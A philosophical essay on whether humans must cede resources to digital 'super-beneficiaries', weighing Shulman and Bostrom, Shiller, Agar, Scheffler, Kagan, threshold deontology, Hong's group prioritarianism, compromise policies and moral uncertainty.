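Ignoring a 1 in 1,000 chance can be reckless. If there were that much chance that a child was inside a seemingly empty building, we would search it before demolishing it, because the search is easy and the demolition can wait. This reasoning supports small precautions for machines that might have welfare, such as not causing them pain for fun, much more clearly than it supports starving people for the machines' benefit.

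Someone who follows Greaves in using gambles to define the size of a gain has fewer grounds for refusing the bet. To refuse, they would have to deny that the machine would gain 1,000 times as much as Ann, or treat doubts about whether the machine is conscious differently from ordinary chances.

The sum also leaves out the possibility that the machine suffers. Let *q* be the probability that each unit of resources gives it 1,000 units of suffering. The expected gain is then 1,000(*p* − *q*). If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 0.95 per cent, the machine's expected gain is only half a unit, and Ann should keep her resources. A tiny chance that a machine has welfare is therefore not enough without some reason to believe that resources would make its life better.

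### Whether experts expect super-beneficiaries

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years later, would come from individuals with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the mean was 23.1 per cent. The most common answer was zero, but a minority gave high estimates that raised the mean.

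The sceptics doubted that anyone could build such a being within ten years, or that companies would want to when smaller systems are cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought welfare would grow more slowly than computing power, because a more intelligent mind might draw finer distinctions between its feelings without having stronger ones. Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything.

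Some experts saw no clear upper limit to welfare and noted that faster hardware could fit far more experience into a year. They also suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects, and that utilitarians might build super-beneficiaries on purpose. They added that even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the world's digital welfare, so their share might be close to nothing or close to everything.

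The participants came mostly from groups that study digital minds or AI, and Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. If this overrepresentation raised the answers, a broader group might have expected even less from super-beneficiaries.

The low median is only limited reassurance, because the question was about capacity for welfare, not how efficiently a mind turns resources into welfare. A mind with 1,000 times our capacity that used 10,000 times our energy would be a poor use of resources. The energy-efficient minds in Shulman and Bostrom's example would not count towards the survey's figure, since each has no more welfare than a human, but their claims would still be enough to displace Ann. The same experts also expected digital minds to multiply quickly. Their median estimate was that, within five years of the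 first one, digital minds could collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans.

### The case for replacing ourselves

For a total utilitarian, refusing to create super-beneficiaries is as bad as refusing to give them resources, if the lost welfare is the same. Shulman and Bostrom write that if creating good new lives has great value, failing to create these beings would be an existential catastrophe, because it would drastically reduce the value of the future. Even people who doubt that premise may have some reason to create them, since it might be true. Shulman and Bostrom think this uncertainty most plausibly supports reserving at least some resources for existing humans, even if using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

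Shiller argues for replacing humanity without assuming totalism. He starts from the widely shared belief that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will be born. This is why it seems wrong to keep warming the planet for profit. He then defends his Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would sacrifice comparatively little. He concludes that we should have artificial offspring and let our species end if those offspring would have much better lives than human children and use resources more efficiently.

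He connects the two principles by asking what it could mean to harm future generations when our actions affect which people will exist. The harm can't be that we make particular people worse off, so it must be that we choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. But people who refuse to create happier successors make the same kind of choice.

One can resist this step by holding that future people are entitled to decent lives, but not to the best lives possible. On this view, causing severe climate change is wrong because it may deprive future people of decent lives. Declining to build a utopia does not by itself do this. If we keep having human children in a world that can support them, those children may have lives well worth living, even though machines could have had better ones.

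Shiller considers several other reasons to preserve humanity. Human flaws might add depth to our lives, but he replies that designers could give artificial beings whichever flaws proved valuable. Medicine might remove our worst problems, but he expects designing a good life from the start to be easier than repairing an evolved body, which would still need food and space. If the world is better for containing many kinds of creature, he argues, artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and we could also keep a few small human communities.

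His proposal is much gentler than full acceptance. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines that people might have fewer children in each generation until no humans were left. He doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to take part, and allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. In effect, he defends a version of the creation claim and leaves out the sacrifice claim. A total utilitarian could not accept so slow a transition, because at the energy ratio of 120, eight billion people who lived for another 40 years would use enough energy for 38.4 trillion years of digital life.

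Even in this gentle extinction, we would probably lose more than "comparatively little", since many people's plans centre on children and grandchildren. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. That is a reason to have artificial descendants, but we could have them without giving up human ones.

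### People who want a successor

Some people in the technology industry now openly favour replacing humanity with AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity may not be its best carrier. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed with him. Vox also describes the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022 and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

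Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AI systems to children and objects to the assumption that we should control them. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (Slashdot, *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). The interview comes from a Wall Street Journal essay that Landymore attributes to David A. Price in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

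Most of these people don't make the utility monster's argument. Faggella comes closest, since he hopes that AI will have blissful experiences far beyond ours. Verdon puts his faith in a universal tendency towards more intelligent systems, but if welfare requires feeling, a totalist would consider a brilliant successor that felt nothing a disaster. Sutton's remark gives a reason not to favour humans because of their DNA, but someone could accept that and still want to keep them all alive because of their welfare.

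Other industry leaders say they want something different. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools to help people and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 post in which Altman wrote that humans could either fade away after creating digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it.

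Critics also have a debunking argument. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces part of the appeal of replacement to pessimism about humanity. People who think of humans as cruel and irrational apes will be less afraid of losing them. This may explain why some people welcome a successor, but like the debunking arguments on the other side, it doesn't show that they are wrong. Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A happy machine's life would also be valuable to the machine, so this is a reason to protect humans but not to count only them.

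### Refusing to build

Someone who fears the monster's claims may conclude that it is safest never to create it. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues against creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. They would be super-patients, and a total utilitarian would give their welfare no extra weight. But his reasoning also applies to super-beneficiaries, because it concerns what we would owe to beings with stronger claims than ours.

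Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, but thinks this would still be bad for us. We accept that a few people may have to die in an emergency to save many others, but we don't kill people to provide benefits such as a new medical treatment, though we do perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys for this. Agar thinks people have this protection because nobody has a higher moral status than they do. If post-persons did, we might be in the monkeys' position. We couldn't complain about their decisions, because those decisions would be right, but we could complain about the earlier decision to create post-persons.

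One argument holds that people would lose their protection if we created post-persons, beings of higher status than us. Its evidence is that beings of lower status generally give way to those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to help humans. However, carrots and monkeys also lack the capacity for practical reasoning that many philosophers think protects people. The examples fit equally well with the view that this capacity protects anyone who has it, whatever other beings exist. On that view, creating post-persons would not remove our protection.

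Agar doubts that post-persons would give us enough in return for our sacrifices. He compares us to the monkeys that suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, since we would treat every human patient before giving a monkey an expensive new therapy. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that Agar's post-persons, unlike people, who often mistreat animals, never mistreat anyone. Douglas therefore compares our prospects to those of animals in a world where people treated them only in justified ways. Those animals might be no worse off than in a world without people, depending on how much compensation people owed them.

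Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be justified even if it made us worse off. Imagine a world with all the animals that now exist but no people. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Adding them would not clearly be wrong. Someone who is glad that humans came to exist despite the harm to other animals will find it awkward to reject the monster solely because it would harm us. They could say that we have a special right to protect ourselves, but then the animals would have had the same right to prevent our creation.

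*Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar's argument unfairly favours ordinary persons. *The perils of post persons* sides with Agar and calls it astonishing that philosophers and scientists would work towards their own obsolescence.

Douglas suggests enhancing existing people as a less hostile way to create superior beings. If Ann became a super-beneficiary, she would receive the resources instead of losing them. But she would need to remain the same person through the change, and under total utilitarianism, enhancing her would be justified only if it took no more resources than building an equally efficient mind from scratch. Shiller expects that building from scratch will usually be easier.

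Agar's refusal depends on the belief that we owe nothing to beings we never create. If that is right, people can prevent the monster's needs by not creating it, just as a couple who can't afford a child can decide not to have one. A totalist thinks this comparison ignores the value the child's life would have had.

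## Whether a moral theory can accept only part of the claim

Refusing to build a utility monster doesn't settle what to give one that somebody else has built. Many people would want to give it something, but not everything. A principle that allowed this would have to keep protecting people as the monster became more efficient at turning resources into welfare. If it protects them from a monster that gets 1,000 times as much welfare from resources as they do, but not from one that gets a million times as much, the protection lasts only until someone builds the more efficient monster.

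### Favouring one's own life

Ann can agree that the monster's world is better and still think she may put her own life first. Scheffler (1994) defends this permission in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* and calls it an agent-centred prerogative. It lets people give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. They are always allowed to bring about the best outcome, but they may decline when the sacrifice is too large compared with the good it would do.

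Kagan (1984) restates the idea with a multiplier, *M*, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, a review of the book's first edition. Ann may count her own gains and losses at up to *M* times their real size. If a unit of resources is worth one unit of welfare to her and *k* units to the monster, she may keep it if *k* is no greater than *M*. If *M* is 10,000, she may keep the unit when *k* is 1,000 but must give it to the monster when *k* is 10,001. Kagan points out that the prerogative differs from egoism only if *M* is finite. Under any prerogative of this kind, Ann must therefore give up the unit once *k* is large enough.

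Ann could raise *M* to justify refusing more efficient monsters, but the same multiplier determines what she owes to other people. If *M* is 10,000, she may save her own life instead of the lives of 10,000 strangers who would each lose as much as she would, and if *M* is a million, she may let a million die. A prerogative strong enough to let her refuse an extremely efficient monster would also excuse her from almost any serious sacrifice for human beings.

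The prerogative also doesn't protect Ann from other people. Scheffler rejects constraints on producing the best outcome, so Ben may take her food and give it to the monster. Kagan adds that the prerogative permits people to do harm as well as to allow it. Most of us think we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but if *M* is large enough to excuse us from paying, we may also kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. If *k* is 1,000 and *M* is 10,000, Ann may keep her food, Ben may take it for the monster, and Ann may then steal it back.

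A totalist who adopts the prerogative accepts the value claim but limits how much Ann must give up under the sacrifice claim. The prerogative doesn't affect the allocation claim when the person handing out the resources has no stake in who gets them. The creation claim may be harder for Ann to refuse than the sacrifice claim. Suppose people find 100 unowned units of resources, which would give them 100 units of welfare, and only Ann can build a monster to use them. Building it would add 99,900 units of welfare. Even if Ann lost everything she has by building it, her loss of one unit of welfare would count for at most 10,000, so she would have to build it.

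In a footnote, Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others would gain. If dying is such a sacrifice, no value of *k* obliges Ann to starve. *M* is then effectively infinite when her life is at stake, and she may let any number of strangers die to save herself. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a prerogative without a fixed proportion between the agent's sacrifice and others' gain. For example, morality might require more of Ann as the monster's gain rises, but never more than half of what she owns, whatever the value of *k*. We would need a reason to set the limit at half.

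Kagan also doubts that Scheffler has justified the prerogative. Scheffler observes that people care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and thinks morality can reflect this by not always requiring them to bring about the best outcome. Kagan asks why the fact that people don't do something should excuse them from doing it. He suggests that commitments and close relationships may be valuable and may need this freedom to survive. But if their value justifies the prerogative, a defender of the monster can ask whether the monster's welfare is even more valuable.

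### Forbidding people to take

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. A deontologist can accept the allocation claim but still forbid anyone to take what people already have. If that prohibition is absolute, it holds whatever the value of *k*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* attributes this absolutism to Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

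How much an absolute constraint protects people depends on what it forbids. One version of deontology forbids using a person's body, labour or talents without their consent. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, because they can't be saved without his body. But a bystander may turn a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, because the five would be saved even if that one weren't there. So the monster may not eat Ann, but it might be allowed to take wild fruit she depends on, since the monster would benefit just as much if she had never existed. Food she grew herself is better protected, because taking it uses her labour.

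A constraint on taking doesn't help people who need resources that nobody owns. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes mixed theories that default to consequentialist reasoning when no constraint or permission applies. On such a theory, if totalism supplies the ranking, an official with no stake in the matter should give the monster every unowned unit, whether *k* is a million or 1.01. Unborn children own nothing, so although the constraint keeps today's people alive, their descendants may have only what those people can leave them.

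Many deontologists find absolute constraints fanatical. They would permit torturing one innocent person if it were the only way to save a million others from a hidden nuclear bomb. Threshold deontologists hold that constraints apply until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough, and that consequentialist reasoning applies beyond that point.

Suppose the constraint against starving people gives way once the net gain exceeds 50,000 units. If *k* is 1,000, moving one person's unit to the monster produces a net gain of 999. Starving fifty people is then forbidden because it gains only 49,950 units, but starving fifty-one is allowed because it gains 50,949. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has pointed out a similar oddity in cases where killing an innocent person would save a group that is one short of the threshold. It may become permissible to put one more person in danger so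 that the killing saves enough people.

It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold is passed. If ordinary utilitarian reasoning then applies, the other forty-nine people in our example should starve too. If we consider them separately, they keep their food, because taking it would gain only 48,951 units.

A sliding threshold avoids these results by rising with the seriousness of the wrong. If the monster's net gain must exceed 50,000 units for each person who starves, adding victims doesn't help it meet the threshold. A monster with *k* at 1,000 isn't permitted to starve anyone, but one with *k* at 60,000 may starve everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the harm we do ourselves. The threshold works much like Scheffler's multiplier, but it magnifies the victims' losses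 instead of the agent's own.

### Where to put the threshold

Any threshold needs a number, and it is hard to justify one number over another. Why may we torture someone to save a thousand people but not nine hundred? In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) reports Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

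There can be a good reason to have a threshold even if its exact number is arbitrary. It is hard to show that the voting age should be 18 rather than 17 or 19, but easy to show that it shouldn't be 5 or 50. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness when we roughly agree about where the threshold lies. It is less helpful with the monster, because one moderate deontologist might demand a gain of 5,000 units per victim and another might demand five million, and we have no experience that would help us judge who is closer.

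Cook, who defends moderate deontology, argues that we can locate thresholds without being arbitrary by appealing democratically to people's common-sense intuitions. But most participants in Kahane and Caviola's vaccine study said that no number of saved lives could justify killing ten humans, so a majority vote would produce an absolute constraint in that case, not a threshold. The method also relies on intuitions about very large quantities, and many of the monster's defenders think we should distrust those intuitions.

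A threshold deontologist can avoid much of this problem by limiting which gains count. The usual examples of justified exceptions to a constraint involve preventing a disaster, such as a nuclear explosion. If only preventing terrible harm can override a constraint, Nozick's monster never reaches the threshold, because a contented being suffers no terrible harm when it doesn't become happier. Chappell's monster in agony could still reach it, as could a billion digital minds that would die without our electricity. This limit holds at every *k*, but the deontologist must explain why preventing agony can justify starving someone when no amount of added bliss can.

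### Whether high stakes must win

High enough stakes can seem to override both prerogatives and constraints. Mogensen calls this idea the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use it to argue that, because the long-term future could contain so much value, we often ought to do whatever is best for it.

Mogensen argues that the principle is false. He uses Scanlon's example in which we can spare Jones electric shocks only by interrupting a football match. If enough people are watching, their combined enjoyment is worth more than sparing Jones, and the amount at stake grows without limit as the audience grows. Yet many people think we ought to rescue him anyway, and Mogensen's argument requires only that we are permitted to.

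This example weakens the case for full acceptance less than it might seem, because the monster, like Jones, has far more to lose than anyone else. We can believe that trivial pleasures never add up to a reason to leave Jones in pain and still think that an enormous gain to one being overrides Ann's claim to her dinner.

Mogensen also discusses whether duties are transitive, which matters more for partial acceptance. A defender of the monster might argue from a small concession to full acceptance by claiming at each step that we ought to choose the slightly better option. But "ought to do A rather than B" may not be transitive, even though "better than" is (if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C).

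Suppose a train is about to kill five people. We ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let it kill the five. We also ought to let it kill the five rather than push her in front of it, which would stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living. If these duties were transitive, it would follow that we ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her. But pushing her is better for her, since she survives, and worse for nobody.

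Someone can therefore agree to each concession without automatically owing the monster everything, but they should be able to say what changes along the way. In the train example, it matters whether we use the person's body to stop the train. Taking somebody's last loaf may differ in a similar way from declining to give them an extra one, but raising *k* from 1,000 to 1,001 doesn't seem to make a moral difference by itself.

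Greaves and MacAskill's own wording of the principle, which *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls extremely modest, says that one ought to choose "a near-best option", but only when there are no serious constraints and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. This gives people who are already comfortable a strong reason to let the monster have most of what nobody owns, but no reason to starve for it. It may also let them take a small share. If they take one of 100 unowned units, total welfare is 99,001 instead of 100,000. The loss stays at about one per cent however large *k* becomes, so they may take the unit if 99 per cent of the best counts as near-best.

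### Treating humanity as a group

Hong tries to justify a share for humanity without relying on constraints or prerogatives. He argues that we should care about the welfare of groups as well as that of individuals. In one example, we can protect 100 polar bears that have five units of welfare each per year, or build a shopping mall that gives 1,000 people one extra unit each per year. Building the mall adds 1,000 units and loses 500, but many people would rather save the bears. Hong's explanation is that welfare matters more when it goes to a group that has less of it in total, though one could also explain the preference by valuing biodiversity.

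On his theory, group prioritarianism, the value of an outcome is

*g*(total welfare of the monsters) + *g*(total welfare of the humans),

where *g* always rises but rises more slowly as a group's welfare grows. Suppose the monsters get a share *m* of the resources and the humans get a share *h*, with *m* + *h* = 1. If *g* is the square root, we have to maximise √(*km*) + √*h*. With *k* at 1,000, Hong finds that the humans should get about 0.1 per cent. With *k* at 10,000, they should get about 0.01 per cent, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

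We can work out the general case by letting *g*(*w*) = *w*ᵃ, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The value to maximise is (*km*)ᵃ + *h*ᵃ. At the best division, moving a tiny amount of resources from one group to the other makes no difference, so

*k*ᵃ *m*^(*a* − 1) = *h*^(*a* − 1), and therefore *m*/*h* = *k*^(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

For the square root, *a* is ½, so the ratio of the shares is *k*. A smaller *a* gives the humans more, but the exponent is always positive, so their share falls towards zero as *k* grows.

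With logarithms, by contrast, the best division gives each group half, whatever the value of *k*. The logarithm of *km* is the logarithm of *k* plus the logarithm of *m*, so changing *k* changes the value of every division by the same amount and doesn't affect which is best.

| How a group's welfare *w* counts | Human share when *k* = 1,000 | Human share when *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √*w* | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
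| *w*^(1/4) | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| *w*^(1/10) | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| log *w* | 50% | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 96.9% | 99.9% |

The function in the last row levels off even faster than the logarithm. With this function, a more efficient monster gets less because it needs so few resources to become well off. The logarithm is the dividing line between functions for which humanity's share shrinks toward zero as *k* grows and those for which the monsters' share does.

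A small share of the resources may not keep anyone alive. In the world of a hundred people who each need one unit to survive, 0.1 per cent of the resources is a tenth of a unit, which is too little for one person. On the square-root version, it is then best to give the monsters everything, which gives a value of about 316.2, compared with 315.6 if one human survives. With *k* at 1,000, keeping one human alive increases the total value only if there are resources for at least 251 people. With enough for eight billion, the best division supports about eight million.

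Hong assumes consequentialism, so it doesn't matter who owns the resources initially. If the humans own everything and *g* is the logarithm, they should give half to the monsters. His theory therefore implies part of both the sacrifice claim and the allocation claim. The square-root version also implies the value claim, since the monsters' world scores 316 and the people's world scores 10, though some mixed divisions score higher than both.

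### How many groups there are

The shares depend heavily on who counts as a group. If there are *n* groups of monsters with the same *k*, the human share is

1/(1 + *n* × *k*^(*a*/(1 − *a*))).

Even if the humans' share doesn't depend on *k*, it can shrink towards zero as new kinds of monster appear. Under logarithms, the share falls from 50 per cent with one group of monsters to 9.1 per cent with ten and one per cent with 99. Under the square root, with *k* at 1,000, it falls from 0.1 per cent with one group to 0.01 per cent with ten.

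Dividing humanity into several groups has the opposite effect. If each of the hundred people counts as a group and there is one monster, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. The people then get about 9 per cent under the square root and 99 per cent under logarithms. They would be better off against Nozick's lone monster if Hong didn't group them together. His theory helps people when there are enough monsters to overwhelm them under ordinary prioritarianism.

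Hong suggests that a morally relevant grouping should help to explain large differences in welfare. Dividing humans from super-beneficiaries does this, unlike grouping people by the first letter of their surnames. But the same rule could also divide super-beneficiaries from each other. If fast minds get 1,000 times as much welfare from resources as we do, and minds with intense pleasures get a million times as much, the ratio between those two groups is the same as the ratio between fast minds and us.

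Hong considers a critic who counts everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare as a group. If no two people are equally well off, every individual becomes a group, and the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Hong replies that we can't identify the relevant groups without relying on our judgements about how to distribute resources. Nobody thinks that Bob deserves extra help for being a minority of one. This reply excludes silly groups, but it also weakens the argument for humanity's share, because someone who doubts that humans deserve a separate share can doubt that they are a relevant group for the same reason.

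People could also abuse the theory by creating groups. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare oppresses its bald members slightly, leaving them with a total of 499 units and everyone else with a total of 500. If we add the square roots of each group's welfare, the society's value rises from √1,000 ≈ 31.6 to √499 + √500 ≈ 44.7. Hong thinks it is ridiculous that this would make the world better, so he adds a principle that we can't compare populations that contain different groups.

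This principle blocks the creation claim, because it implies that adding a new group of monsters doesn't make the world better. Once the monsters exist, we can compare sharing the world with letting humanity die out, since the human group has existed in both cases. Sharing is better if *g* is concave enough and humanity gets enough to live on. But the principle also implies that oppressing the bald to form a new group doesn't make the world worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

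Hong's theory may also require us to consider a group's past welfare. If two people are equally well off, but one belongs to a people that once had a golden age, the other has a stronger claim to a chocolate bar. Hong accepts this because it explains why we might owe reparations to a group after its oppression has ended. The implication is harder to welcome when humanity is the group with the longer past. If we use logarithms, a new group of monsters would get everything until it had used as many resources as humans ever had, assuming each unit of resources had always given humans one unit of welfare. If the universe still has vast resources left to use, this might hardly matter.

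Hong's most worrying objection involves a few fabulously happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If *g* is concave enough, it can be better to create one more royal with a merely acceptable life than to double everyone's welfare in the larger group. Hong considers changing how the theory measures a group's welfare, so that average welfare matters more as the group grows. He also considers accepting the result, because insects vastly outnumber humans, and always favouring the larger group could require us to give everything to the insects.

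Logarithms avoid this result. Doubling a group's welfare always adds about 0.69, and one more royal adds less than that unless their life contains as much welfare as all the others together. But doubling the welfare of ten royals counts for as much as doubling the welfare of a trillion people who are barely getting by, which is still very hard to accept.

### What a lasting limit costs

If humans are to keep a share however large *k* becomes, the justification for that share can't depend on how much the monster gains. An absolute constraint against taking what people already own would provide such a justification, but its supporters have to say why they would let a million people die in a nuclear explosion to avoid torturing one. If they allow an exception to prevent the explosion, they have to explain why the monster's welfare can never justify another exception.

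A moral theory can accept only part of the monster's claim to resources in general if it adds up the logarithms of each group's welfare, but this makes a group's complete loss of welfare infinitely bad. If the polar bears were about to lose all their welfare forever, no benefit to humans or monsters could compensate. Adding one to each group's welfare before taking the logarithm avoids this, and still leaves humans with 49.5 of 100 units when the monster gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit as they do (*k* = 1,000). But a large enough benefit to others could then outweigh the complete loss of the bears' welfare, or of ours.

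A fixed list of groups would stop new kinds of monster from reducing humanity's share. Its defenders would have to explain why a mind that arrives after the list closes must share with all the other monsters, however different it is from them. They could argue that humanity was here first, but that is a weaker reason for keeping half the universe than for keeping a house.

A theory could combine all three. Suppose the hundred people may always keep their 100 units, all the monsters count as one group, and logarithms decide who gets anything that nobody owns. If we ignore past generations, the monsters would receive the next 100 units, since the people already have that many, and the two groups would then share every later discovery equally. Raising *K* to a trillion would not change this. But if a critic refuted the constraint, the theory could allow the people's food to be taken whenever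 the monsters had less than half. If a critic showed that the monsters formed 99 groups, the people's share of each later discovery could fall to one per cent.

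## Whether a compromise over resources would last

People who can't agree on a moral theory may still agree on how to divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest such a compromise and compare it with the two extremes. Policy A gives humans all the resources, policy B gives super-beneficiaries all of them, and policy C, the compromise, gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

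It is easy to see why C would nearly satisfy a totalist. Suppose there are a million units of resources and the efficiency ratio, k, is 1,000. B then produces a billion units of welfare, and C produces 999,900,100. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90 per cent as good as A by ordinary human standards, because digital minds could make the world so rich that a tiny share of its wealth would be a fortune. The scores are as follows, assuming that people die if they get nothing:

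| Policy | Score by totalism | Score by ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0.1% | 100% |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 90% or more |

### What 0.01 per cent would buy

How well C scores for humans depends on economic growth. Mathers explains in his *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* that the settlement can work because a world full of digital workers would produce far more than ours does.

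The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, or roughly 2,400 watts for each of its 8.2 billion people. If people kept 0.01 per cent of that, each would have about a quarter of a watt. A human body needs about 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, so adopting Policy C today would kill almost everyone.

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If digital minds captured all of this energy and gave humans 0.01 per cent of it, humans would have 3.8 × 10²² watts, nearly two billion times what the world uses now. Each of today's 8.2 billion people could use almost a quarter as much energy as all of humanity does now.

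There is a dangerous period between these two points. Total energy use would have to grow 10,000-fold, to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, before 0.01 per cent of it matched what people use today. That is slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people would have less energy than they do now until industry had spread into space. That growth would take about 13 years if energy use doubled every year, but more than 300 years at three per cent a year.

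A better settlement would guarantee people their present amount of energy until 0.01 per cent of the total exceeded that amount. The digital minds might see this as favouritism, but Mathers points out that many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who aren't disabled. If humans need more to stay alive, a state may give them more. By a totalist's standards, the guarantee would also sacrifice very little, because a short delay makes little difference to a civilisation that could last a million years.

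### Whether people would settle for so little

Mathers also complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain their figure of 90 per cent. Presumably they think extra resources do little for someone who is already very rich. But Mathers notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people in such a world might find new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

The figure is right only if welfare levels off quickly as energy increases. Suppose every tenfold increase in a person's energy above the 100 watts needed for survival adds the same amount of welfare. The Sun's whole output, divided among today's population, would put each person 14.7 of these steps above survival. Cutting the supply to 0.01 per cent of that removes four steps and leaves 10.7, so C is only 73 per cent as good as A. For C to be 90 per cent as good as A, the four lost steps would have to be a tenth of the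 total, so each person in A would need 10⁴⁰ times the energy required for survival.

People might accept C even at 73 per cent. Today's 2,400 watts are only 1.4 steps above survival, so by this measure C would give people nearly eight times their current welfare.

Some people's preferences don't level off. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. To that person, C might be worth only 0.01 per cent as much as A. The same could be true of people with the "humanity forever" view described in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, who think a great future must be recognisably human in its values. They might welcome digital minds that shared those values, but if the super-beneficiaries had alien values, C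 would leave almost the whole future without what these people care about.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Suppose A and B are equally likely without a settlement. Totalists and people who want to protect humanity can then each expect a score of about 50 per cent. C gives totalists 99.99 per cent and humanity's supporters 90 per cent. Humanity's supporters should therefore reject C only if they have more than a 90 per cent chance of getting A, and totalists only if they have more than a 99.99 per cent chance of getting B.

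Shulman and Bostrom also give moral reasons for the split. It hedges against our having chosen the wrong moral theory, and it reflects the variety of moral views people hold. They would also include measures to prevent anyone from producing misery with superhuman efficiency, even if humans have to give something up as a result. Nearly everyone can support these measures, since people can live well without creating beings in agony.

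MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain on a larger scale. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians took all the other galaxies we can reach. If there are a billion of these, the first group gets only about a billionth of the total, yet both groups get nearly everything they want. Sometimes the two sides may not have to divide the resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

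These bargains work best when at least one side is easy to satisfy. A totalist can strike an excellent bargain with someone who wants a comfortable life on Earth. Neither side gains much by trading if both want to use every galaxy and each considers the other's use worthless, as when a totalist bargains with someone who wants to fill the universe with temples.

### When one person is unsure

Someone who is unsure which theory is true faces a similar choice. One method is to maximise expected moral value, which averages an option's value across the theories, weighting each theory by their credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true).

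This method tends to favour B. Suppose no digital mind exists yet, and Ann has to choose a policy for a future with a million units of resources, in which C would leave one unit for each of a hundred people alive now. She has 1 per cent credence in totalism and 99 per cent in the view that only people already alive matter. Moving from C to B takes the people's last 100 units and raises total welfare by 99,900 units, the same gain as in the original world of a hundred people and one monster. The expected gain is 1 per cent of 99,900, or 999, and the expected loss is 99 per cent of 100, or 99. Ann should therefore choose B over C, although she is 99 per cent sure that B would be much worse. Any credence in totalism above one in a thousand would be enough to favour B.

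Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this happens quite generally. As more lives depend on a choice, expected moral value increasingly favours totalism or a critical-level view over its rivals, even for someone who considers those views unlikely. Their example is a plan to settle 100,000 planets, each for 200,000 years. Each planet would have a tenth of the Earth's population, living half as well, and the plan would reduce the quality of life on Earth by 10 per cent for a century. The stakes are then 100 million times as large under totalism as under a view that counts only existing people, so a credence in totalism of just over one in 100 million is enough to favour the plan.

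Greaves and Ord don't rule out treating this as a reason to reject the method, but they compare their examples to insuring a house against an unlikely fire, which is sensible, rather than to giving a mugger your wallet because he promises an astronomical reward. They think an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in totalism or critical-level views, and that their examples overturn only mild preferences. The point about mild preferences doesn't apply to policy B, since few people have only a mild preference against human extinction.

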